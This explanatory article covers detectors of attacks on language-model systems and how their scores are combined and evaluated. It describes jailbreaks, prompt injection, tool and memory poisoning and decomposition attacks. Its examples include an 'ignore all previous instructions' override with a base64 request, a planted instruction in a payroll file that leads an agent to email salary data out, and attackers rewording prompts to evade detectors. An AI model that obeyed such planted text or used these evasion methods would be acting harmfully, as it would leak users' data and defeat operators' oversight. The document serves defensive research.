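# Combining structural and text-based detectors of attacks on language model systems

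## What text detectors and structural detectors see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. An *agent* is an LLM that can use tools to read files, search the web, send email or run code, and it chooses which tool to call at each step. Anyone who can influence the text that enters such a system can try to make it misbehave. An attack detector is a classifier that scores a record of the system's activity. When the score is high, the operator can block the action, ask a human to review it, or log it.

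Text detectors score wording, while structural detectors score form or relations, such as whether a passage claims an authority it lacks or whether the contents of a private file ended up in an outgoing message. Combining their scores, for instance by averaging them, makes sense if each catches attacks that the other misses. Whether they complement each other this way depends on the attack, each detector's input, and how it scores that input.

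### The attacks

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the system's own user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or might encode a forbidden request, for example in base64, so that it no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker is also the user, who tries to override higher-trust instructions, mainly the system prompt, which is the text a developer places before every conversation.

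Sources differ on whether "prompt injection" includes jailbreaking. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, and researchers often group the two. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) train the detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* on both jailbreak requests and injections, so "prompt injection" in a paper's title can cover both.

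In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for an agent to retrieve them. The user is often the victim. The attack works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. In August 2026 OWASP's members ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

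In *tool poisoning*, the attacker plants text in an agent's tools. An agent picks a tool by its name and description. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) describes attackers who write instructions into those descriptions or hide malicious behaviour in the tool's code. Poisoned descriptions can work without any malicious code. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a catalogue of 284 attacks on agents, also lists function names and parameter schemas (the specifications of what a tool accepts) as things attackers can manipulate.

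*Memory poisoning* targets what an agent stores between sessions. An ordinary injection has to be in the model's context every time it takes effect. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, because later sessions retrieve the entry as trusted knowledge. Some payloads are easy to spot because they contain phrases like "remember" or "from now on". Others contain no suspicious wording. For example, a false statement about which portal the finance team uses for payments looks like any other fact worth keeping. An attacker can also repeat one claim across several documents, since an agent that condenses its history tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. Each document may then look normal even though the pattern across them is odd. Kim and colleagues assume the attacker can write to the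 memory directly, while Dash and colleagues assume the attacker can only leave content where the agent will come across it.

*Decomposition* splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents the attack as a sequence of requests q₁, …, q_L. Each request changes the state of the agent and its environment, and later requests can use what earlier ones produced. In the paper's example, an attacker leaks a confidential report through a series of ordinary operations, from locating the report to sending its contents outside. A multi-turn jailbreak is a similar attack carried out in conversation. In an example from *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks what the Yahoo data breach was, then which vulnerabilities the intruders exploited, and finally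 how people typically gain unauthorised access to email accounts in such breaches.

These families can overlap in a single incident. For example, a planted web page may cause a memory write, and the memory may redirect a payment a week later. A detector that examines only one of these events misses part of the evidence.

### Inductive bias

A finite set of training examples does not determine how a classifier should treat a new input. Suppose that in every attack in a training set, the text contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and the agent mails a private file to an outside address, and that no harmless case has either feature. A rule that flags the phrase and a rule that flags the path from private file to outside address would both fit the data perfectly. Which rule a classifier learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into it that determine which patterns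 it learns easily and how it generalises.

A model that counts words in the prompt will learn an attack's telltale phrase because it cannot represent the path of tool calls, while a model that sees only a graph of those calls can only learn the path. Both classify every training example the same way, but their results differ when an attacker phrases the instruction politely, or when the telltale phrase appears in a security newsletter that the user wants summarised.

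The bias is mostly a matter of degree. A large text model that receives the agent's whole log could detect that a string from one call reappears in a later one. But its design doesn't single out that pattern, so it will probably need more examples than a graph model for which a programmer has already encoded the link.

### From an input to a number

An *encoder classifier* splits the text into short fragments. A neural network, the encoder, converts each fragment into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. A final layer reduces these to a single number z, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, z = 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the network on labelled examples until attacks tend to get high scores. Akinrele and Gowda fine-tune two standard encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, this way.

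They also train a much simpler text detector. It counts the single words and adjacent pairs in a prompt, reduces the counts of those that are common across prompts, and multiplies each result by a learned weight. It picks up stock attack phrases quickly but doesn't account for how two distant clauses relate, which an encoder can represent, at least in principle.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts with the material and a question, such as whether the requests so far serve a harmful purpose. It can work without training on labelled attacks, and its inductive bias comes from its earlier training and from how the developer words the question. The developer has to turn its text answer into a number, most crudely by counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The developer can also ask for a rating, or use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as against "no". For comparison,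 Song and colleagues use a monitor that gives yes-or-no judgements on a growing history of requests, and they rank sessions roughly by how early the first "yes" appears. NIST cautions that LLM-based detectors are themselves open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

A *rule-based structural score* uses no learning at the scoring stage. Akinrele and Gowda call theirs the Instruction Boundary Violation Score (IBVS). The program converts the prompt to lower case, removes invisible characters and compares the result with a fixed library of patterns, each with a fixed weight. In one of their examples, the prompt tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and output a secret word in base64. The override adds 3.6 and the encoding request adds 2.8. The combination adds another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. Some patterns subtract points. For example, a homework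 or research context subtracts 1.2, but only if the program finds no sign of override, evasion or harm.

Another of their prompts asks for the next steps in using a known exploit to gain privileges on a computer and hide the evidence. It scores 0.9. The request is plainly harmful, but it contains no attempt to change who gives the model its orders, and IBVS puts most of its weight on such attempts. An encoder trained on harmful requests has a different bias and might well rank the two prompts in the opposite order. The raw IBVS totals are also on a different scale from a probability, which matters when combining the two.

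### A session graph, worked through

A *session graph* represents one agent session, with operations as nodes and their order or data flow as edges. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) builds such graphs from traffic over the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a file called payroll.txt and check the time of the next meeting. The file contains a few lines of salary figures and a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. In three calls, the agent reads the file, checks the calendar and, following the planted instruction, sends an email with the salary figures in the body.

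Each call becomes a node. The order of the calls gives two edges, from the file to the calendar and from the calendar to the email. For data flow, Zavrak compares strings. It adds an edge between two calls if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier response or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. The file and the body of the email both begin "Payroll October", which gives a third edge, directly between the file and the email. The rule is fairly crude. It adds no edge if the later call paraphrases the response and avoids those opening words, or if the response is longer than 1,000 characters.

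A *graph neural network* (GNN) gives every node a list of numbers, called a vector, and then mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours. This mixing is *message passing*. In Zavrak's notation, slightly simplified, one round is

h_i(new) = σ( GNN( h_i, { h_j : j ∈ N(i) } ) )

where h_i is the vector of node i, N(i) is the set of nodes that share an edge with it, GNN stands for a learned way of mixing, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

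In a hand-made example, each vector has two entries. The first is 1 if the call returns private data and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the call sends data out and 0 otherwise. Mixing adds half of the node's own vector to half of the average of its neighbours' vectors. The email node starts at (0, 1). Its neighbours are the file at (1, 0) and the calendar at (0, 0), which average (0.5, 0), so the email node moves to (0.25, 0.5).

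| Call | Start | Mixed, with the data-flow edge | Mixed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |
| Check calendar | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Send email | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The nonlinear step adds the two entries, subtracts 0.6 and replaces any negative result with zero. With the data-flow edge, the file and email nodes are both 0.15 and the calendar node is 0. Without that edge, all three are 0. The result is positive only where private data and an outgoing message are adjacent in the graph.

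To produce one score for the whole session, a *readout* step pools the nodes. Zavrak takes the average and the maximum over all nodes and passes them to a small classifier. If we use only the maximum, multiply it by 40, subtract 3 and apply the logistic function, the score is 0.95 with the edge and 0.05 without it. A real network learns these constants from labelled sessions, has hundreds of entries per vector and runs two or three rounds. Each extra round extends a node's reach by one edge, so a second round here would carry a weaker trace of the file to the email through the calendar, even with no direct edge.

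Zavrak also defines a baseline that pools the starting vectors directly, without a graph. In the example, this baseline would detect that the session involved private data and an outgoing message, but it would return the same score whether or not the data had flowed into the message.

A legitimate request could produce the same structure as the attack in the example. Suppose the user had asked the agent to read the payroll file, check that a colleague in accounts was at work, and email the colleague the figures. The tools, the edges and the score of 0.95 would all be the same. Only the recipient's address, the user's request and the planted line distinguish the leak from the errand, and all of these are text. Zavrak can therefore attach text to the nodes, as 768 numbers that summarise the wording of each call's arguments and response. These numbers cover only the first 512 characters of each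 field, so an instruction further down a file would not affect that node's numbers. Song and colleagues give their edges types and directions, add the permissions of each operation, and train one network on text and structure together, which is called *joint encoding*.

### New data, or the same data processed differently

Two detectors can give different answers because they receive different data or because they process the same data differently. These reasons are easy to confuse, since papers often describe both as adding a structural signal.

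The program computes IBVS from the words of the prompt, so the score is a different way of processing information the encoder already receives. Given unlimited training data, a flexible enough text classifier could learn to reproduce IBVS, and the score would then add no information. With a few thousand examples, IBVS may still help through inductive bias, because its rules supply knowledge that the encoder would otherwise have to learn from the data.

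Building a graph does not by itself change this. G-Guard, a detector by Huang and colleagues, extracts people, things and concepts from a user's queries, links each query to the concepts it mentions, and merges the graphs from successive turns. A harmful term from the first question therefore stays connected to an innocuous-looking fourth question. The graph is still made from the user's words, and a text classifier that received the whole conversation would have the same words. G-Guard does have more data than a classifier that receives only the latest query, because it also receives the earlier turns. It gets a different kind of extra data by looking up a similar labelled question in a separate database. Whether a detector has "new data" thus depends on what the other detector receives, and a fair test of graph processing has to give both detectors the same stretch of conversation.

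An agent's log contains facts that no prompt contains, such as which tool ran, with what arguments, and where the result went. A detector that reads the log as well as the prompt therefore has more information. Provenance also adds information. Kim and colleagues distinguish content-based guardrails, which inspect what an input contains, from source-based ones, which check where it came from, for instance against a list of permitted web addresses. A content-based filter that receives only a paragraph cannot tell whether it came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

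The data available to a detector also depends on when it runs. Zavrak's detector classifies a session after the last call, when the record is complete but the email has already been sent. Song and colleagues score a proposed action before it runs, using the history up to that point. A filter on the user's first message has less data than either.

The label "structure only" can also be misleading, because removing the text from a graph's nodes does not remove everything the text contributed. Song and colleagues draw some of their edges from textual cues, and they note that their detector without node text can still retain traces of wording through the graph's shape. Zavrak's data-flow edges likewise come from matching strings.

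An attacker who writes the whole prompt controls the input to both the encoder and IBVS, and can reword it until both scores are low. A log of actions is harder to manipulate, because a leak has to send the data somewhere. But an attacker who controls a poisoned tool can still influence the log, because it includes whatever the tool returns.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 50 attacks and 200 harmless sessions, with these counts:

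| Score | Attacks | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 30 | 4 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 10 | 16 |
| Under 0.5 | 10 | 180 |

An operator who flags every session that scores 0.5 or higher catches 40 of the 50 attacks. The *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of attacks flagged, is 40/50 = 0.80. The operator also flags 20 of the 200 harmless sessions, so the *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of harmless sessions flagged, is 20/200 = 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the TPR to 0.60 and the FPR to 0.02. Each threshold, with its TPR and FPR, is an *operating point*. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, unlike the share of alarms that are real.

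*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table's 50 attacks and 200 harmless sessions form 10,000 pairs. If sessions in the same row count as tied, each of the 30 attacks in the top row scores higher than 196 harmless sessions and ties with 4, which gives 198 points per attack and 5,940 for the row. The 10 attacks in the middle row add 188 points each, and the 10 in the bottom row add 90 each. The total is 8,720, so the AUROC is 0.872.

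A judge that returns only yes or no has a single operating point, so its AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Thresholding the scores in the table at 0.5 would lower the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.85, because it would remove the distinction between the top two rows.

*Macro-F1* depends on a threshold. The F1 score of a class is 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of cases correctly assigned to that class and E is the total number of errors. At the 0.5 threshold there are 30 errors, made up of 10 missed attacks and 20 false alarms. The F1 score is therefore 80/110 = 0.727 for attacks and 360/390 = 0.923 for harmless sessions. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.825, so the smaller class counts as much as the larger one.

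At the 0.8 threshold, macro-F1 is 0.828, practically the same as at the other setting. Yet one setting interrupts a tenth of harmless sessions, while the other interrupts a fiftieth but misses twice as many attacks. Akinrele and Gowda therefore assess how well a detector ranks cases separately from how it performs at a low false-positive rate. Macro-F1 would give little guidance to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, and AUROC would not be enough either, since it averages over many thresholds that this operator would never use.

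## Theory: when a second detector helps

Suppose an operator runs detector A, which misses 20% of attacks at its current threshold, and is considering adding detector B, which misses 30%. B is weaker, but it might catch most of the attacks A misses, or almost none of them. That depends on how many attacks both detectors miss, which the operator can't work out from the miss rates alone.

### When both detectors miss

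For each attack, write down 1 if A misses it and 0 if A catches it, and keep a second record for B. Call the miss rates m₁ and m₂. The product of the two entries is 1 only when both detectors miss, so the probability of a joint miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no record with average m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Therefore

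P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

where φ (phi) is the *miss correlation*, the correlation between the two records. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to stacks of jailbreak defences. People who multiply miss rates to argue for stacking are assuming that φ is zero.

If two detectors miss 20% and 30% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.5, the figure rises to 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.152, or about 15%.

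| Of 1,000 attacks | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 60 | 152 | 200 |
| Only A misses | 140 | 48 | 0 |
| Only B misses | 240 | 148 | 100 |
| Both catch | 560 | 652 | 700 |

Adding B catches the attacks that only A misses. At φ = 0.5 there are 48 of these, about a third of the 140 there would be if the detectors were independent. So a positive correlation reduces the benefit of adding B but does not remove it.

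The last column shows the limit for this pair. Two detectors can't jointly miss more attacks than the better one misses alone, which is 20% here. Setting the formula equal to 0.20 gives φ = 0.14/0.183, or about 0.76. In general, if m₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible φ is √( m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)) ), which equals 1 only when the miss rates are equal.

This makes φ hard to compare across pairs. For detectors that miss 5% and 50% of attacks, the cap is 0.23, and at that value the weaker detector catches nothing that the stronger one missed. For the pair in the table, the same φ would leave a joint miss rate of 10%, and B would catch about half of A's misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore caution against comparing φ between pairs with different miss rates without first normalising it, for example by dividing it by the cap.

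### The price in false alarms

The joint miss rate is the miss rate of an operator who flags a session when *either* detector fires. This operator also collects the false alarms of both detectors. If A and B flag shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless sessions, the same identity gives the share that both flag, with a separate correlation for false alarms, and

P(either flags) = f₁ + f₂ − P(both flag)

Suppose each detector has an FPR of 5% and an operator flags a session when either one fires. The combined FPR is 9.75% if the false alarms are independent and 7.4% if they have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation among false alarms helps this operator because two false alarms on one harmless session cause only one interruption. If errors are independent and the detectors miss 20% and 30% of attacks, an operator who requires both to fire gets an FPR of 0.25% but misses 20 + 30 − 6 = 44% of attacks.

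A fair comparison is between the pair and the best single detector, retuned to the pair's FPR. Comparing the pair's 6% miss rate with A's 20% is unfair because the pair raises nearly twice as many false alarms. An operator willing to accept that many false alarms could have lowered A's threshold and missed fewer attacks with A alone.

How much retuning helps depends on how A's scores are distributed. Suppose the scores for attacks and for harmless sessions follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. If A catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, then lowering its threshold until the FPR is 9.75% reduces its misses from 20% to 11.7%. The pair still misses fewer attacks than this if the two detectors' misses are independent. At φ = 0.5, the pair misses 15.2%, so the operator would do better to leave B out and lower A's threshold. The two options miss the same share of attacks when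 φ is about 0.31. If the false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, the pair's FPR is 7.4%. At that FPR, A alone misses 15.0%, practically the same as the pair.

An operator who can't accept any extra false alarms would have to raise both thresholds. If false alarms are independent, keeping the pair's FPR at 5% means each detector can flag only about 2.5% of harmless sessions. At those thresholds, A misses 30% of attacks, and B misses 41% if its scores also follow normal distributions. Together they miss 12.3% if the misses are independent and 23.6% if φ is 0.5. The second figure is higher than the miss rate of A alone at its original threshold.

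*Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* (2008) similarly warns that combining yes-or-no decisions can reduce overall performance when one classifier is much better than the other. It also describes a method that chooses the two thresholds jointly for a fixed rate of wrongly accepted impostors. If the operator knows the score distributions exactly, this method can't do worse than the better classifier alone, because it can set the weaker classifier's threshold to a value where that classifier never affects the decision.

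### The best possible rule

Flagging when either detector fires wastes information. A score just under the threshold counts the same as a score of zero, although two borderline scores together may be strong evidence of an attack. The *likelihood ratio* uses the scores themselves:

L(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁, s₂ | attack) / p(s₁, s₂ | harmless)

L compares how often a session's pair of detector scores occurs among attacks with how often it occurs among harmless sessions. The operator flags the session when L is at least some threshold t.

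Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set up the problem that this rule solves. A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, and they compare tests with the same rate of the first error. Mathematics can minimise one error for a given rate of the other, but someone has to decide which is more serious, as in Laplace's question, which they recall, of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. For an attack detector, the hypothesis is that the session is harmless, so the first error is a false alarm.

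The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that no test is more powerful than the likelihood-ratio test at a given significance level. Here, this means that no other rule based on the same two scores has a higher TPR than the likelihood-ratio test at the same FPR.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that has the same FPR. Apart from the score pairs that both rules flag, the pairs that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags produce as many false alarms as the pairs that only the other rule flags. Every pair in the first group has L ≥ t and every pair in the second has L < t, so the first group contains at least as many attacks. The other rule can be a threshold on A's score alone or on B's score alone, so the joint rule is at least as good as either detector alone at the same FPR.

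In the example with normal distributions, at an FPR of 5%, A alone misses 20% of attacks. If the two scores are independent among attacks and among harmless sessions, flagging when either detector fires misses 12.3%, and the likelihood-ratio rule misses 4.9%. The likelihood-ratio rule misses 14.4% if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, and 19.9% if the correlation is 0.9, so adding B to A barely helps at that level.

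All this assumes that the operator knows the distributions. Neyman and Pearson distinguish a *simple* hypothesis, which fixes every probability, from a *composite* one, which leaves some open. The lemma concerns simple hypotheses. "This session is an attack" is simple only if the mix of attacks is known and fixed. When attackers switch from jailbreaks to memory poisoning, the numerator of L changes, and the old rule may no longer be the best.

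In practice the operator also has to estimate L from examples. Dividing each score into ten bands gives 100 combinations, so with 50 labelled attacks at least half contain no attack. A crude estimate of L is zero in all of those, whatever its true value. The operator could instead assume that the scores are independent, estimate a ratio for each and multiply the two, which requires only 20 bands. But if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, this method counts nearly the same evidence twice, and in the running example it misses 22.5% of attacks, more than A alone.

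A more flexible learned rule can account for the correlation between detectors, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small training set. A rule learned from limited data may perform worse than the best single detector, so operators need to check it on fresh data. However, the method in *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008), which allows for correlated scores, performed consistently well against common alternatives on three biometric databases.

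### Diversity measures

An *ensemble* is a set of classifiers whose outputs are combined. Researchers have proposed many measures of an ensemble's *diversity*, the extent to which its members make errors on different cases. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten of them. Four apply to pairs of classifiers and use the counts in a table like the one above. Let a be the number of cases that both classifiers get right, d the number both get wrong, b and c the numbers that only one or only the other gets right, and N the total.

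| Measure | Formula | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | φ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Disagreement | (b + c) / N | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Double fault | d / N | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Q reaches 1 whenever one detector's misses all lie within the other's, so unequal miss rates don't lower its maximum as they do for φ. But Q is also 1 for two identical detectors. When every case is an attack, double fault is the joint miss rate. Kuncheva and Whitaker count right and wrong answers across all classes. For attack detectors, it makes more sense to count attacks and harmless sessions separately, because misses and false alarms have different consequences.

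The other six measures apply to groups of classifiers of any size. One of them, *difficulty*, is the variance across cases of the share of classifiers that get each case right. For seven classifiers that are each right on 60% of cases, the variance is 0.240 if they are identical and 0.034 if they are independent. It is 0.004 in an example where their errors fall largely on different cases. Some of the measures are near-duplicates. For instance, the Kohavi–Wolpert variance is the average disagreement multiplied by a constant.

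Kuncheva and Whitaker then checked whether diversity predicts how much a majority vote improves on the best member. They first simulated ensembles in which all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent. Here every measure tracked the improvement closely, with rank correlations above 0.93 in size. (A rank correlation compares orderings, so it doesn't require a straight-line relationship.)

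The link between diversity and majority-vote accuracy weakened when pairs of classifiers could differ in how dependent they were. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible ensembles of three classifiers that each get 18 of 30 cases right, and for most diversity measures the correlation with accuracy fell to about 0.52. In one of these ensembles, the errors are negatively correlated on average, which looks like good diversity, but the majority vote is right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each classifier alone.

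The link was weaker still on real data. They built 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers to classify breast tumours, giving each classifier different features of the cell images. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's improvement over the best member. They think designing diverse classifiers is a good idea, but doubt the available measures help much with it. Shipp and Kuncheva likewise found that only double fault and difficulty, which are themselves indirectly linked to accuracy, had a reasonable correlation with the accuracy of some combination methods.

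These doubts apply to predicting a combination's accuracy from φ or Q alone. The joint-miss formula is still exact when the two miss rates and φ are known.

Kuncheva and Whitaker summarise a result by Tumer and Ghosh on averaging the scores of L equally accurate classifiers whose estimation errors have a correlation of δ. Averaging multiplies the classifiers' avoidable error, the part above the lowest possible error rate, by (1 + δ(L − 1))/L. For two classifiers, it halves the avoidable error if δ is 0 but removes only a quarter of it if δ is 0.5. The derivation makes independence assumptions that don't strictly hold, and Kuncheva and Whitaker knew of no evidence on how much this matters.

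Some evidence suggests that mixing types of classifier helps. In *Relationships Between Accuracy and Diversity in Heterogeneous Ensemble Classifiers*, Gilpin and Dunlavy (2009) combined members of single-type ensembles and found that the mixed ensembles could be both more accurate and more diverse. This is encouraging for combining text-based and structural detectors, though they tested general classification problems with no attacker.

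### Where correlated misses come from

Detectors with unrelated designs can still miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain why with a model from software reliability. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. Some engineers hoped to achieve this by having separate teams write the programs. In experiments the failures were strongly correlated, although pairs of programs were still much more reliable on average than single ones.

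In the model, detector A misses a specific attack x with probability θ_A(x), and B misses it with probability θ_B(x). Suppose that for any one attack the two misses are independent. Over the whole range of attacks, the joint miss rate is still

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

and the covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Say half of all attacks are crude and half are careful. A misses 5% of the crude ones and 35% of the careful ones, while B misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are 20% and 30%, as before. Both detectors miss 0.5% of crude attacks and 17.5% of careful ones, which comes to 9% overall instead of 6%. Pooling easy and hard attacks is enough to produce this correlation.

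Now suppose the two halves are blunt injections and decomposition attacks. A, a text detector, misses 5% of the injections and 35% of the decompositions. B, a structural detector, misses 50% of the injections and 10% of the decompositions. The overall miss rates are again 20% and 30%, but only 3% of attacks get past both detectors, half the 6% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks.

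Littlewood and Strigini call it *tailored diversity* when a designer chooses defences because their known weaknesses differ. A designer who only isolates two defences from each other can at best hope for independent failures. Deliberately building the defences in different ways can do better, but the designer can't tell how much better without knowing each one's weaknesses. The argument for pairing text and structural detectors depends on tailored diversity, so it needs miss rates for each attack family.

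Those separate rates also limit the joint miss rate without assuming independence, since within each family it can't exceed the smaller of the two detectors' miss rates. In the second example the limits are 5% for injections and 10% for decompositions, so at most 7.5% of attacks overall get past both detectors. With only the overall rates, the limit would be 20%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore urge evaluators to report results by type of attack and by operating conditions, such as heavy or light network traffic.

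The two best detectors may not make the best pair. Suppose a third detector, C, misses 25% of attacks and its misses correlate with A's (φ = 0.5). Together, A and C miss 13.7% of attacks, while A and B miss 6% if their misses are independent, even though B is weaker than C.

### An attacker who adapts

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who know about a defence will look for its weakest point, and whether extra components slow them down depends on what the components share. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the 13 root servers of the Internet's domain name system. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server does roughly 13 times the work of breaking into one, but if all the servers have the same back door, the extra work is minimal.

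In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) tested the common belief that an impostor has to fake every trait a biometric system checks. Their system used a likelihood ratio to combine a face score and a fingerprint score, and they estimated the ratio by assuming that the scores were independent within each class. The data came from 517 people. At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors.

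They then simulated a perfect fake of one trait by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with a genuine user's score, leaving the impostor's other score unchanged. The system accepted about 10% of impostors with a fake face and about 70% with a fake fingerprint.

The multiplication causes this. Suppose a very good fingerprint match is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among ordinary impostors, and a poor face match is 100 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The product still favours "genuine" by 100 to 1. But the fingerprint ratio, though correct for impostors who don't fake fingerprints, is badly wrong for any who do.

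An attacker can use the same kind of attack against detectors A and B. Suppose the detectors' scores are independent and normally distributed, the false positive rate is 5%, and the attacker rewords every attack until A's scores for attacks have the same distribution as its scores for harmless sessions.

| Rule | Missed before rewording | Missed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20% | 95% |
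| B alone | 30% | 30% |
| Flag if either fires | 12% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5% | 59% |

The rule that was best before the rewording is now the worse of the two combinations, because A scores the reworded attacks as benign, which offsets B's alarms. B alone does better than either combination. Once the attacker controls A's score, A adds only false alarms, and B needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate within the limit.

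Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect fake is pessimistic. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues make the same point about earlier results in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, and call for a more thorough investigation. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* proposes that the fusion rule account for how secure each biometric is. In a language model system, the rule could give less weight to a score based entirely on what the attacker writes. This would lose some accuracy against attackers who don't adapt, since the unmodified likelihood ratio is already the best rule against them.

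Adaptive attacks also complicate the measurement of φ. The joint-miss formula requires both detectors to judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an evaluator who optimises a new prompt against each detector separately is instead measuring whether the same harmful requests can get past each one. Every request may get past both detectors in separate attacks, even if each detector would have caught the prompts that got past the other. Neither measurement predicts what happens when an attacker works against the assembled system, where a single prompt has to get past every detector and an earlier defence may alter the text that a later one receives.

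## Ways of combining the scores

*Late fusion* combines the output scores of separately trained detectors. Suppose a developer trains a text detector and a graph detector separately, each on a set that is half attacks and half harmless sessions, and reads their scores as probabilities of attack. If the text detector gives a session 0.30 and the graph detector gives it 0.90, the combined score can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.93, depending on the rule used to combine them.

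*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) explains why there are many rules for combining scores. In principle, a classifier should use the probability of every combination of measurements within each class. Those joint probabilities are hard to estimate, so designers make simplifying assumptions, and different assumptions lead to different rules.

### Either, both and noisy-OR

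At a threshold of 0.5, flag-if-either flags the session and flag-if-both does not. When both detectors use the same threshold, flag-if-either gives the same result as checking only the larger score, 0.90, and flag-if-both gives the same result as checking only the smaller, 0.30.

Flag-if-either makes sense if each detector catches attacks that the other misses. It fails when one detector is noisy, because it keeps all of that detector's false alarms. Flag-if-both works only if attacks leave traces in both the wording and the structure. It misses a decomposition attack with innocent wording, because the attacker only has to get past one detector.

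*Noisy-OR* treats the scores as independent chances that something is wrong and computes the chance that at least one thing is wrong. For scores of 0.30 and 0.90, this is 1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.90) = 0.93. A low score never counts as evidence of harmlessness under this rule. The text score of 0.30 raises the total from 0.90 to 0.93, although on balanced data a score of 0.30 suggests a harmless session. Weak signals also accumulate, so ten scores of 0.10 combine to 0.65.

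*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares rules for combining signals on general security alerts. At default settings, summing the signals caught 61% of attacks with 399 false alarms a day, and noisy-OR caught 62% with 290. Taking the maximum caught only 16%, with about one false alarm a day. When noisy-OR gave more weight to signals that rarely fire, it still caught 62%, but false alarms fell to 30 a day. Knowing how often each signal fires therefore mattered much more than the choice between summing and noisy-OR.

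### Averaging probabilities

The average of 0.30 and 0.90 is 0.60. Kittler and colleagues derive the averaging rule by assuming that each score stays close to the share of attacks in the training data, here 0.5. In this example, 0.30 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) and 0.90 is 0.5 × (1 + 0.8). They multiply the two brackets and drop the product of the deviations, here −0.4 × 0.8. This approximation is good only when both deviations are small, which −0.4 and 0.8 are not.

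Kittler and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic in most applications. Yet the sum rule did better than the others in their experiments, which included verifying people's identity from their faces and voices. Their explanation is that errors in the individual scores distort a sum less than they distort a product.

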